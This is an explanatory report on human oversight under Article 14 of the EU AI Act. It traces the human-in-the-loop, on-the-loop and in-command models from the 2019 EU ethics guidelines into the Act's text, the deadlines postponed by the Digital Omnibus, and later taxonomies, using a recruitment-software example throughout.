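# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight, and what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

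## What Article 14 requires, and from whom

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight. It requires whoever develops an AI system that the Act calls high-risk to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without needing national laws to implement it.

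The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts job applications as high-risk, alongside exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Suppose an employer gets 2,000 applications for a post and the software marks 1,900 of them for rejection. The employer could have a recruiter review all 1,900, with no rejection sent until she confirms it. Or the software could send the rejections itself while the recruiter follows the results on a screen, able to reverse a rejection or switch the software off. Does Article 14 require a person to approve each result, or is it enough for someone to watch and be able to intervene?

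The core of Article 14 is a list of things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. In 2019 a Commission expert group named three models of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The Article uses none of these names, so any answer about which model it requires has to be inferred from the list.

### High-risk systems, providers, deployers and overseers

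The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first concerns products, such as medical devices, that are regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The second concerns systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The CV-sorting software falls under employment.

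On both routes, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as shown by the developer's instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, a company that markets a general-purpose AI assistant as fit for every context, without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job candidates.

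The Act splits responsibility between the provider and the deployer, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law, defines both. The provider is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the system is free. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

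A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general assistant with no high-risk classification to rank applicants may therefore be subject to Article 14 itself.

The Act has no defined title for the people who do the overseeing. It refers to them as natural persons "to whom human oversight is assigned", and they are called overseers here. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. A second AI system that checks the first therefore cannot be an overseer, though it may well help one.

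### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Even thorough testing before release does not meet this duty.

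Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. For example, a provider might sell the recruitment software for deciding which applications to read first, and busy recruiters might then use it to reject the lowest-ranked ones. The paragraph singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

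Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a button that reverses a rejection is a built-in measure. A rule that a second recruiter samples fifty rejections a week is a measure for the deployer to carry out, but the provider must still identify it before the system goes on the market.

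Paragraph 4 holds the list. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate" (a qualifier that covers all five items), to do the following:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output;
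- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance from camera images of their faces. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

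### Designing for oversight and staffing it

Almost everything in Article 14 concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers *can* override an output, but it does not require anyone to be present to do so. Providers have no say over whom their customers employ. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, instead requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

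The provider can meet its duty while the employer fails in its own, or the reverse. If the recruitment software has a good override function but the employer assigns oversight to a trainee who is not allowed to contradict the ranking, only the employer has failed. If the software sends rejections instantly and offers no way to recall them, even an experienced recruiter with full authority can do little, and further training would not help because the fault lies in the design.

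The instructions for use link the two duties. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions when using a high-risk system. Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, but it would be hard to read this as permission to skip those measures. If the instructions state that a recruiter must confirm every rejection before it goes out, an employer that lets the software send rejections without that confirmation breaches Article 26, whether or not Article 14 itself requires prior approval.

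Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) without undue delay, and suspend use. This duty falls on the deploying organisation, even if an individual overseer notices the problem.

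### Human involvement does not remove high-risk status

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by putting a person into the process. As Arthur Cox summarises the part on Annex III, human involvement has no effect on classification because it cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system. The Act requires human oversight of a system because it is already classified as high-risk. Recruitment software therefore does not escape that classification on the grounds that it only advises a recruiter who makes the final decision.

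The Commission's reading is more convincing. If the presence of a person took a system out of the high-risk category, Article 14 would no longer apply to it, and the Act would not require that the person be able to understand, override or stop the system. The wording of Article 14 also supports this reading. Item (b) in its list specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions by natural persons, which would make little sense if such systems were exempt.

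The one narrow exception is Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, or improve the result of a task that a human has already completed. A tool that only files incoming job applications under the right vacancy might qualify. According to LexBlog, under the draft guidelines the type of human involvement may help to show that a system fits one of these descriptions. But under the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

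The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems carry limited weight. The Commission presented them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, with no formal timetable for adoption, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft covers only classification and leaves the requirements for high-risk systems to later guidelines. By the end of summer 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither a final version nor guidelines on Article 14.

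### When the duty begins

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Shortly before the earlier date the EU's legislators postponed both. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It sets these dates:

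| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses, such as recruitment) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (products and their safety components) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation makes 43 amendments to the AI Act, and none of them changes the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. It did loosen Article 4, which used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level. Article 26(2) still sets the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

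Some systems will stay outside Article 14 well beyond 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals, the explanatory statements at the head of the regulation, add that once one unit has been lawfully sold, the provider may keep selling units of the same type without meeting these rules, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment program first sold in 2026 could therefore stay in use at private employers for years without having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

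The amending regulation also removes machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the products still covered, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The application of individual requirements, including Article 14, may then be limited. A manufacturer of surgical robots therefore cannot yet know whether Article 14 will apply in full to its products.

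The main reason for the postponement was the absence of technical standards. Article 14 contains no figures for details such as how fast a stop button must work or how many outputs one person can reasonably supervise. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply these details. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to such a standard, authorities must start from the assumption that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Providers may comply in another way, but they must then show that their solution meets the requirements.

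In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out that month. The others were still in development, so for now providers can rely only on the Article's wording to work out what "effectively overseen" means.

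## The three models in the 2019 guidelines and their path to the AI Act

Until the standards arrive, the history of Article 14 helps somewhat to explain "effectively overseen". Under recital 7 of the Act, which In Principle's legal article *Human oversight of AI systems* quotes, the rules for high-risk systems should take into account ethics guidelines from 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission formed in June 2018 with 52 members from industry, universities and civil society, wrote those guidelines. They define the three models of oversight, and the AI Act kept much of the substance of the definitions without the names.

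### Origins of the vocabulary

Engineers were dividing work between people and automatic machinery long before anyone wrote guidelines on AI ethics. In supervisory control, a computer runs a process by itself while a person sets its goals, watches the results and occasionally intervenes. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten levels of automation. At level five, the computer carries out an action only if a person approves it. At level six, it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it. At level seven, it acts first and reports afterwards. The ten levels form a single scale because they all concern control over the same action, and each level gives the machine a little more of that control.

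The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop became widely known through the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch used them to classify robotic weapons by the operator's role. A human-in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. These categories also form a scale of human involvement, since each concerns what a person does about a single attack.

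Engineers who train AI models use "human in the loop" in yet another sense. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's feedback helps to train the model. Someone who labels photographs for a training set is "in the loop" in this last sense, but has no say over what the finished system does. Academic citations don't reliably show who used a term first. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), for example, credits "human-on-the-loop" to a 2016 paper by Nothwang and colleagues, although Human Rights Watch had used the term in 2012.

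"Human-in-command" has a different background. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, called for a human-in-command approach to AI in an opinion of 31 May 2017. It wanted machines to remain machines and people to keep control over them at all times. The opinion covered work, privacy, safety and equality as well as technical control, so it addressed whether and on what terms society should use AI, a much broader question than who approves a given action. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion as rapporteur, later sat on the Commission's expert group, which is a likely route for the term into the guidelines.

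The weapons debate also reached the expert group, through a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, another Commission advisory body. The statement applied the idea of "meaningful human control", first proposed for weapons, to autonomous systems in general. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that this statement was the group's first theoretical input.

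### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the Commission published on 18 December 2018, set ten requirements for AI, including "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". Neither this requirement nor its checklist questions mention any of the three models.

The draft instead tied oversight to a system's autonomy, which a footnote divided into five levels. At the lowest level, programs respond to inputs as their developers coded them to. At level four, a system with a given goal can set its own actions and plans. At the highest level, a system must understand the rules and conventions of the setting it operates in. More autonomous systems needed more testing and stricter governance. The experts also wanted "more or earlier human intervention" for systems with a greater impact on society.

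The 2019 guidelines already included several of the powers now in Article 14. People using an AI system, especially at work, had to be free to depart from the course it had chosen or recommended. The checklist asked whether there was a "stop button", both for systems that learn by themselves and for systems that make decisions autonomously. It also asked whether people could take control at each stage if needed, and who in the organisation was responsible for checking this. A passage on robustness described a fallback in which the system requests a human operator before it continues. In that design, the system acts without human approval unless something has gone wrong.

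The override and the stop button therefore appeared in the group's work before the three models. At least part of the list in Article 14(4) goes back to a draft in which the three models played no role in the oversight requirement. This complicates the view that Article 14(4) is the 2019 typology turned into law.

A six-week public consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments, and the group also met representatives of the member states in January 2019. The sharpest disagreements Smuha reports were about artificial general intelligence, machines that make moral judgements, and whether the text was too gloomy or too cheerful about AI, and had little to do with models of oversight. It is unclear why the group added the three models between December and April, but Smuha describes a wish to go beyond principles and tell developers what steps to take, and offering a choice of named models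 would fit that aim.

### The three definitions of April 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) appeared in final form on 8 April 2019. The ten requirements had become seven, with "human agency and oversight" at the head of the list. Organisations could achieve oversight, the group wrote, through mechanisms such as these:

- Human-in-the-loop is the capability for "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
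- Human-on-the-loop is the capability for "human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with "monitoring the system's operation".
- Human-in-command is the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects included, plus the ability to decide "when and how to use the system in any particular situation". It can include deciding not to use the system in a given situation, setting how much discretion people have while using it, and ensuring that someone can override its decisions.

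The guidelines use the words "such as" to introduce the three models as examples of oversight, so an organisation could follow the guidelines with some other arrangement.

The guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the "capability" for human intervention in every decision cycle. Taken literally, this covers recruitment software that allows a recruiter to step in before each rejection, even if she usually lets the rejections go out. This report uses a stricter meaning, in which no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published on the same day as the guidelines, endorsed the seven requirements and repeated the definitions in a footnote, but omitted the word "capability". Its definition therefore requires the recruiter to act on each application, not only to be able to.

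The group did not explain its remark that such intervention is often neither possible nor desirable, but examples are easy to find. A car's automatic emergency brake has to work faster than a driver could approve it, and a spam filter would be pointless if its user had to confirm every message it blocked. The remark is the only value judgement in the three definitions, and it is about the model with the most human involvement, so it is hard to treat human-in-the-loop as the group's ideal and the other models as compromises.

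The human-on-the-loop definition joins two activities that may be years apart and involve different people. Intervention happens during design, when engineers at the software company decide, for instance, that the program must ignore gaps in a CV. Monitoring happens in operation, when a recruiter at the employer watches the results. The definition doesn't require anyone to be able to correct the system while it runs. A recruiter who saw a suspicious run of rejections and could only report it to the software company would still fit the definition, as long as the company could change the design. In the terms used here, that recruiter is monitoring without power to intervene. Human Rights Watch would not count an operator in the same position as on the loop, because its definition depends on the ability to override.

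Human-in-command is the broadest of the three models. It covers the system as a whole and its effects on society, as well as its use in "any particular situation" and individual decisions. Under its last element, the person in command can *ensure the ability* to override a decision without being the person who overrides it. For example, a head of personnel who tells recruiters that they may reverse any rejection, and buys software that lets them do so, has exercised command even if she never looks at an application.

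### Why the three models are not a ladder

The 2019 definitions of the three models concern different objects. Human-in-the-loop is about one decision, human-on-the-loop is about a system, first as engineers design it and then as it runs, and human-in-command is about the use of the system. Unlike Sheridan's levels and the weapons categories, the three models do not form a scale from most to least human control. In Principle's article ranks them this way, describing the basic difference as the degree of human engagement, with human-in-the-loop as the most invasive model.

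The article's example of human-in-command supports this. An AI system decides on pay rises, and the people in command check that its results as a whole keep to a defined level of parity, without looking at individual decisions. Their task differs in kind from approving each pay rise. They could find a bias visible only across hundreds of cases, which someone approving rises one at a time could miss, but they could also overlook an absurd decision about one employee.

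An employer can apply all three models to the same system, so they are not mutually exclusive levels of oversight. For example, a head of personnel who decides to use recruitment software only for posts that attract more than 500 applications is in command. An analyst who helped set the software's criteria during design and monitors its rejection rates each week is on the loop. A recruiter who confirms each rejection before it goes out is in the loop. The employer could also have the recruiter without the other two. If a parent company has imposed the software and nobody at the employer can refuse to use it, the recruiter is still in the loop for every application, but nobody at the employer is in command.

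The expert group placed the override under human-in-command, whereas the weapons debate made it the defining feature of human-on-the-loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, follows the weapons tradition and describes an on-the-loop supervisor who can monitor, intervene and override. A later taxonomy by Baum and Laux, as summarised in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), also lets the person on the loop prevent, modify or override what the system produces. If a software company promises a customer "human-on-the-loop oversight", the definitions from the weapons debate and its successors require that the recruiter be able to reverse a rejection, but the 2019 definition does not.

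### Less oversight, more testing

Under the December 2018 draft, the more autonomy a system had, the more testing and the stricter governance it needed. The final guidelines of April 2019 replaced autonomy with human oversight as the criterion, so that the less oversight a human could exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needed, "all other things being equal". The European Commission adopted the new version in its policy paper.

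If a recruiter checks every rejection, she may catch some of the software's mistakes before they hurt anyone. If nobody checks, the mistakes reach the applicants, so the software company has to find more of them in advance. The employer also needs other safeguards, such as regular audits and a named person who answers for the results.

The change of trigger shifted the focus from the system itself to how people oversee it. The draft's five-level scale ranks systems largely by how they process information about the world. If two employers use identical recruitment software but only one has a recruiter confirm each rejection, the software has the same level at both. Under the final rule, the employer without a recruiter needs more testing and stricter governance.

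The rule applies only "all other things being equal", because the stakes also matter. The Commission compared a system that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses cancer, and accepted less stringent supervision for the book recommender. A book recommender that nobody oversees may therefore still need less testing than a closely supervised diagnostic system.

A harder problem is that the rule requires a way to tell which of two arrangements involves less oversight, and the definitions of the three models do not provide one. One recruiter might confirm 1,900 rejections in an afternoon, spending a few seconds on each. Another might confirm none, but carefully study a sample of fifty and have the power to halt the software. Only the first is in the loop, yet the second may well exercise more oversight.

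The 2019 guidelines accept less oversight if testing and governance make up for it. Article 14 of the AI Act does not give providers this option, because it directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, and it requires oversight measures that match the system's autonomy. Thorough testing therefore does not allow a provider of highly autonomous recruitment software to leave out the means of overseeing it.

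### The White Paper and the assessment list of 2020

The Commission stopped using the three names before the expert group did. In February 2020 it published a White Paper on AI, a policy document that sets out options for legislation. The appropriate type and degree of human oversight, in its view, would depend on the intended use of a system and the effects on people. It then described four possible forms, without presenting them as a complete list:

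| Form of oversight | The Commission's example |
|---|---|
| A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect | Rejecting an application for social security benefits |
| The output takes effect at once, but a person can intervene afterwards | Rejecting an application for a credit card |
| A person monitors the system in operation and can intervene in real time and deactivate it | A stop button in a driverless car |
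| Designers impose constraints on how the system operates | A driverless car that stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable |

The four forms are clearer than the 2019 definitions. Under prior review, the output has no effect until a person has validated it, so being able to intervene is clearly not enough. The Commission also split human-on-the-loop into two separate forms of oversight, monitoring and design constraints. It explicitly gave the person who monitors the power to intervene and switch the system off, which the 2019 definition had left out.

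Review after the event is new as a separate category. It fits recruitment software that sends rejections immediately but lets applicants ask a recruiter to look again. The recruiter does not approve rejections in advance and does not have to watch the software as it runs, so neither human-in-the-loop nor human-on-the-loop describes her work well.

None of the White Paper's four forms of oversight corresponds to human-in-command. All four apply to systems that an organisation is already using, so none covers the choice of whether to use a system. EU policy still addressed that choice, because the White Paper dealt with risky uses by other means, but the idea of oversight became narrower.

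The High-Level Expert Group on AI continued to use its own terms in the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist with which organisations can assess their own AI systems. The list, presented on 17 July 2020, revised an earlier version that more than 350 stakeholders had helped to test. According to the online handbook *Human Agency and Oversight*, it has 19 questions on that subject. One, reproduced in Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), is whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, or is overseen by a human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command.

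Respondents could choose as many of these answers as applied, which is further evidence that the group did not see the models as levels on a single scale. Another question was about a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely. The group had first asked about a stop button in 2018 and had added the point about safety in the checklist in its April 2019 guidelines. Article 14 later included a similar idea.

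### The drafting of Article 14

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 14 of the proposal already had five paragraphs and a list of five abilities, close to those in force today. Neither the article nor the recital explaining it mentioned human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command. Among the Commission's main texts, the policy paper of April 2019 used these names but the White Paper of February 2020 did not, and they never appeared in the legislative text.

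Much of the content of the 2019 models survived in the AI Act. The guidelines' definition of human-in-command includes deciding not to use a system in a particular situation and ensuring that someone can override its decisions. Item (d) of Article 14(4), in the version on the European Commission's website, lists the same two powers together and keeps the phrase "in any particular situation", so the drafters very probably worked from the definition. But the guidelines give these powers to whoever has authority over the system as a whole, which in a company usually means management, while Article 14 gives them to the overseer, who may be a recruiter reviewing job applications.

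Neither the White Paper nor the recitals explain why the names disappeared, but two reasons seem likely. A law that covers both surgical robots and exam scoring could hardly prescribe a single model for every system, and the Commission had already written in the White Paper that the type of oversight would vary from case to case. The definitions would also have made poor legal duties. A provider can build a function that reverses a rejection, and an authority can test whether it works. It is much less clear how an authority would test for human-on-the-loop oversight, because the definition combines engineers' work before the sale with a recruiter's work after it.

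The Council, which represents member state governments, agreed its position in December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Both institutions changed Article 14 without restoring the three models.

Most of the Council's changes made the duties more flexible. Under the proposal, overseers had to be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The Council deleted "fully" and qualified the whole list with the words "appropriate and proportionate". In the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, it required the two checks to be separate and added the exception for law enforcement and border matters.

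Parliament wanted oversight to reflect a system's specific risks, level of automation and context, and paragraph 3 of the final text includes this idea in slightly different words. Parliament also added that the stop procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The same amendment made an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The negotiators kept the safe-state requirement but dropped the exception. They also kept the Council's phrase "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can still argue that a particular way of stopping its system would be too dangerous, but it has to rely on that general qualifier.

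### Recitals 27 and 73

Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 27 summarises the seven principles of the 2019 guidelines. Under these principles, human agency and oversight means that people develop and use AI systems as a tool that "serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy", and that works in a way humans can appropriately control and oversee.

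The recital defines oversight differently from the 2019 guidelines. Its wording comes almost unchanged from Article 4a in Parliament's amendments, which would have set general principles for all AI systems, high-risk or not. The negotiators left that article out of the final Act but used its language in the recital. The recital therefore attributes to the expert group a definition that Parliament wrote. That definition describes the purpose of oversight but does not mention the three models or specify whether anyone must approve, monitor or command.

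Recital 73 explains Article 14 and is more specific. People should be able to oversee how high-risk systems function, ensure that they are used as intended, and address their impacts over the whole lifecycle. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to the human operator. It should also help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene, or stop it if it does not perform as intended. In Principle's article infers from "where appropriate" that lawmakers did not mean to require providers to include these functions in every high-risk system.

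The built-in constraints correspond to the design constraints in the White Paper, and the concern with impacts over the lifecycle resembles the broad view of human-in-command. Here too, the text adopts the substance of the models without using their names. A provider that describes its product as "human-on-the-loop" can cite recital 7 and the guidelines behind it as the source of the phrase. To comply with Article 14, it still has to show that overseers can do the things on the list, including the override, which the guidelines' definition of human-on-the-loop leaves out.

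## How to tell the models apart

Definitions of human-on-the-loop differ on whether the person can correct anything, so an employer learns very little from the label alone. To know what its recruiter will be able to do, the employer needs a description that doesn't depend on which definition the software company used.

### The same words for different arrangements

Computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" for very different jobs, as Baum and Laux point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). It can mean an annotator who labels the examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain, or a manager who could in theory overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The learning system gets no labels without the annotator, but the hiring recommendation may well take effect even if the manager does nothing.

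*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of criteria for assessing AI applications, defines human-in-the-loop more strictly. An application qualifies only if it can't complete any task without a person operating it or confirming the result. Human-on-the-loop covers applications that normally work by themselves, such as automated lending decisions, as long as people can override the decisions afterwards. If people can't override them, the application is human-out-of-the-loop.

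Words about timing cause even more confusion. "Ex ante", Latin for "beforehand", has at least three meanings in recent guidance on oversight:

- The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, uses it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) for oversight before a system goes into operation.
- In Principle's article uses it for oversight of a running system before its output has any effect.
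- Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses it in a guide to Article 14 for human-in-the-loop oversight.

"Real-time" oversight has two conflicting meanings. The EDPS uses the term for oversight in which an operator can still review the system's behaviour and intervene before the output takes effect. The In Principle article uses it for oversight in which the person becomes aware of the output as it takes effect, too late to prevent it. A contract that promises "real-time oversight" therefore may or may not let a person block an output before it takes effect.

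Because of these differences, the same arrangement can get different labels. In Principle gives the example of an AI system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating, but only after a person has reviewed each case and approved the removal. The article calls this a rigorous form of human-on-the-loop, because it treats ex ante, real-time and ex post oversight as three variants of that model. AESIA reserves "ex ante" for human-in-the-loop, so a Spanish company following its guide would call the same system human-in-the-loop. The AI Act contains neither term, so no legal definition settles which label is correct.

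### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose to stop asking where the person stands in relation to a loop and to look at cause and effect. Their taxonomy covers systems in operation, and its two main definitions, in plain words, are these:

- A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can't produce an effective output without that person's contribution.
- A person is on the loop if the process always produces an effective output by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override the output, or to do the same to the process itself.

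"By default" means what happens when nobody outside the process steps in. With a person in the loop, nothing goes ahead until that person allows it. A person on the loop can redirect the process, but it can run without them.

For Baum and Laux, a gate becomes a switch at one of the nine steps on an older ten-level scale, the move from level five (approval) to level six (a limited time to veto). The scale comes from the 1978 report on undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed it into a framework that rates each stage of a task separately, so a system may gather information by itself but leave the decision to a person.

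The difference between requiring a recruiter's approval and giving her a chance to veto matters when she is absent, distracted or overloaded. Suppose the recruitment software marks 1,900 applications for rejection at five o'clock on a Friday, just after she has gone home. If the software needs her approval, all 1,900 are still waiting on Monday, but if it gives her an hour to veto, every rejection has gone out by six. If she had stayed and had time to read everything, she could have stopped the same mistakes under either arrangement.

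The models also fail differently when the reviewer is absent. A system that needs her approval to act keeps applicants waiting longer than they should, while one that acts unless she stops it sends rejections that nobody has checked. For job applications the delay is clearly the lesser harm, but this isn't true of every system. A hospital alarm that stayed silent until a nurse approved it would be more dangerous than one that sounded by default and let her turn it off.

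On the causal account, in-the-loop and on-the-loop are different kinds of oversight, and neither implies more careful supervision than the other. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" 1,900 times without reading anything is still in the loop, because no rejection can go out without her click.

A person on the loop who watches and deliberately does nothing has no causal effect on that output. Baum and Laux don't consider this watching idle, because she would have stopped a defective output. When she intervenes, she becomes necessary for that one result, as a person in the loop would be. An observer who saw a recruiter change a single rejection therefore couldn't tell which model the employer was using without also knowing what happens to the rejections she doesn't act on.

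Which model applies depends on where one process ends and another begins, and a single label for a whole system can be wrong for some of its functions. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. In an emergency, the car brakes by itself too fast for the driver to correct it, so the driver is neither in the loop nor on the loop for that function.

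Recruitment software can also need to be split into separate processes. Suppose it automatically rejects clearly unsuitable applicants but holds borderline applications until a recruiter decides. As a single process, this fits neither definition, because her decision isn't required for every output and the process doesn't always run by default. The definitions apply if the two groups of applications are treated as separate processes. They don't cover a recruiter who can only watch, because she is neither necessary for an output nor able to change one.

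### When the person on the loop can act

Baum and Laux divide human-on-the-loop oversight into three modes according to when the person can act. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors operations as they happen and can intervene at once. For example, a recruiter watches rejections queue up on a screen and can pull one out before it goes to the applicant.

In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews the system's work periodically, for instance in daily logs or weekly audits. This is too late to change the decisions under review, so corrections aim at the system's future behaviour, for example through new settings or retraining. The field study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least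 five conversations a week. They couldn't correct answers that students had already read, but their feedback could improve later ones. It led to only one update of the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits on the system's actions before it runs and revises them based on how it behaves.

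Oversight is synchronous if a person can intervene before the individual output takes effect, and asynchronous if they can't, regardless of how much time passes. An official who has three days to stop a letter from going out is overseeing synchronously, whereas an engineer who reads the log ten seconds after a rejection has reached the applicant is overseeing asynchronously.

### The Spanish guide

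AESIA's guide is one of the few documents in which a national AI authority has told companies which of the models to use. Dated 10 December 2025, it came out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies and authorities worked together on how to comply with the AI Act. The guide isn't legally binding, and it predates the Digital Omnibus.

The guide contains two sets of definitions. Its introduction repeats those of the High-Level Expert Group on AI almost word for word, although in the English version the "design cycle" in the definition of human-on-the-loop has become the "life cycle". Section 4.2.5, which gives the practical advice, defines the terms differently and calls them levels:

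- Human-in-command means that a human being has ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions about it. AESIA wants companies to take this into account in every case.
- Human-in-the-loop means that a person intervenes in every action of the system. The oversight is "ex ante", and the action is only partly automated.
- Human-on-the-loop means that a person oversees actions after the system has carried them out. The oversight is "ex post", and the action is fully automated, but a person must be able to reverse it later.

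The change matters most for human-on-the-loop. A company that read only the introduction could design a system for engineers to adjust and staff to monitor. Under section 4.2.5, it would also have to let someone reverse individual actions. Human-in-command has changed less. According to In Principle's article, too, it should as a rule always be present. That makes it a condition for using a system, so the only choice is between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop.

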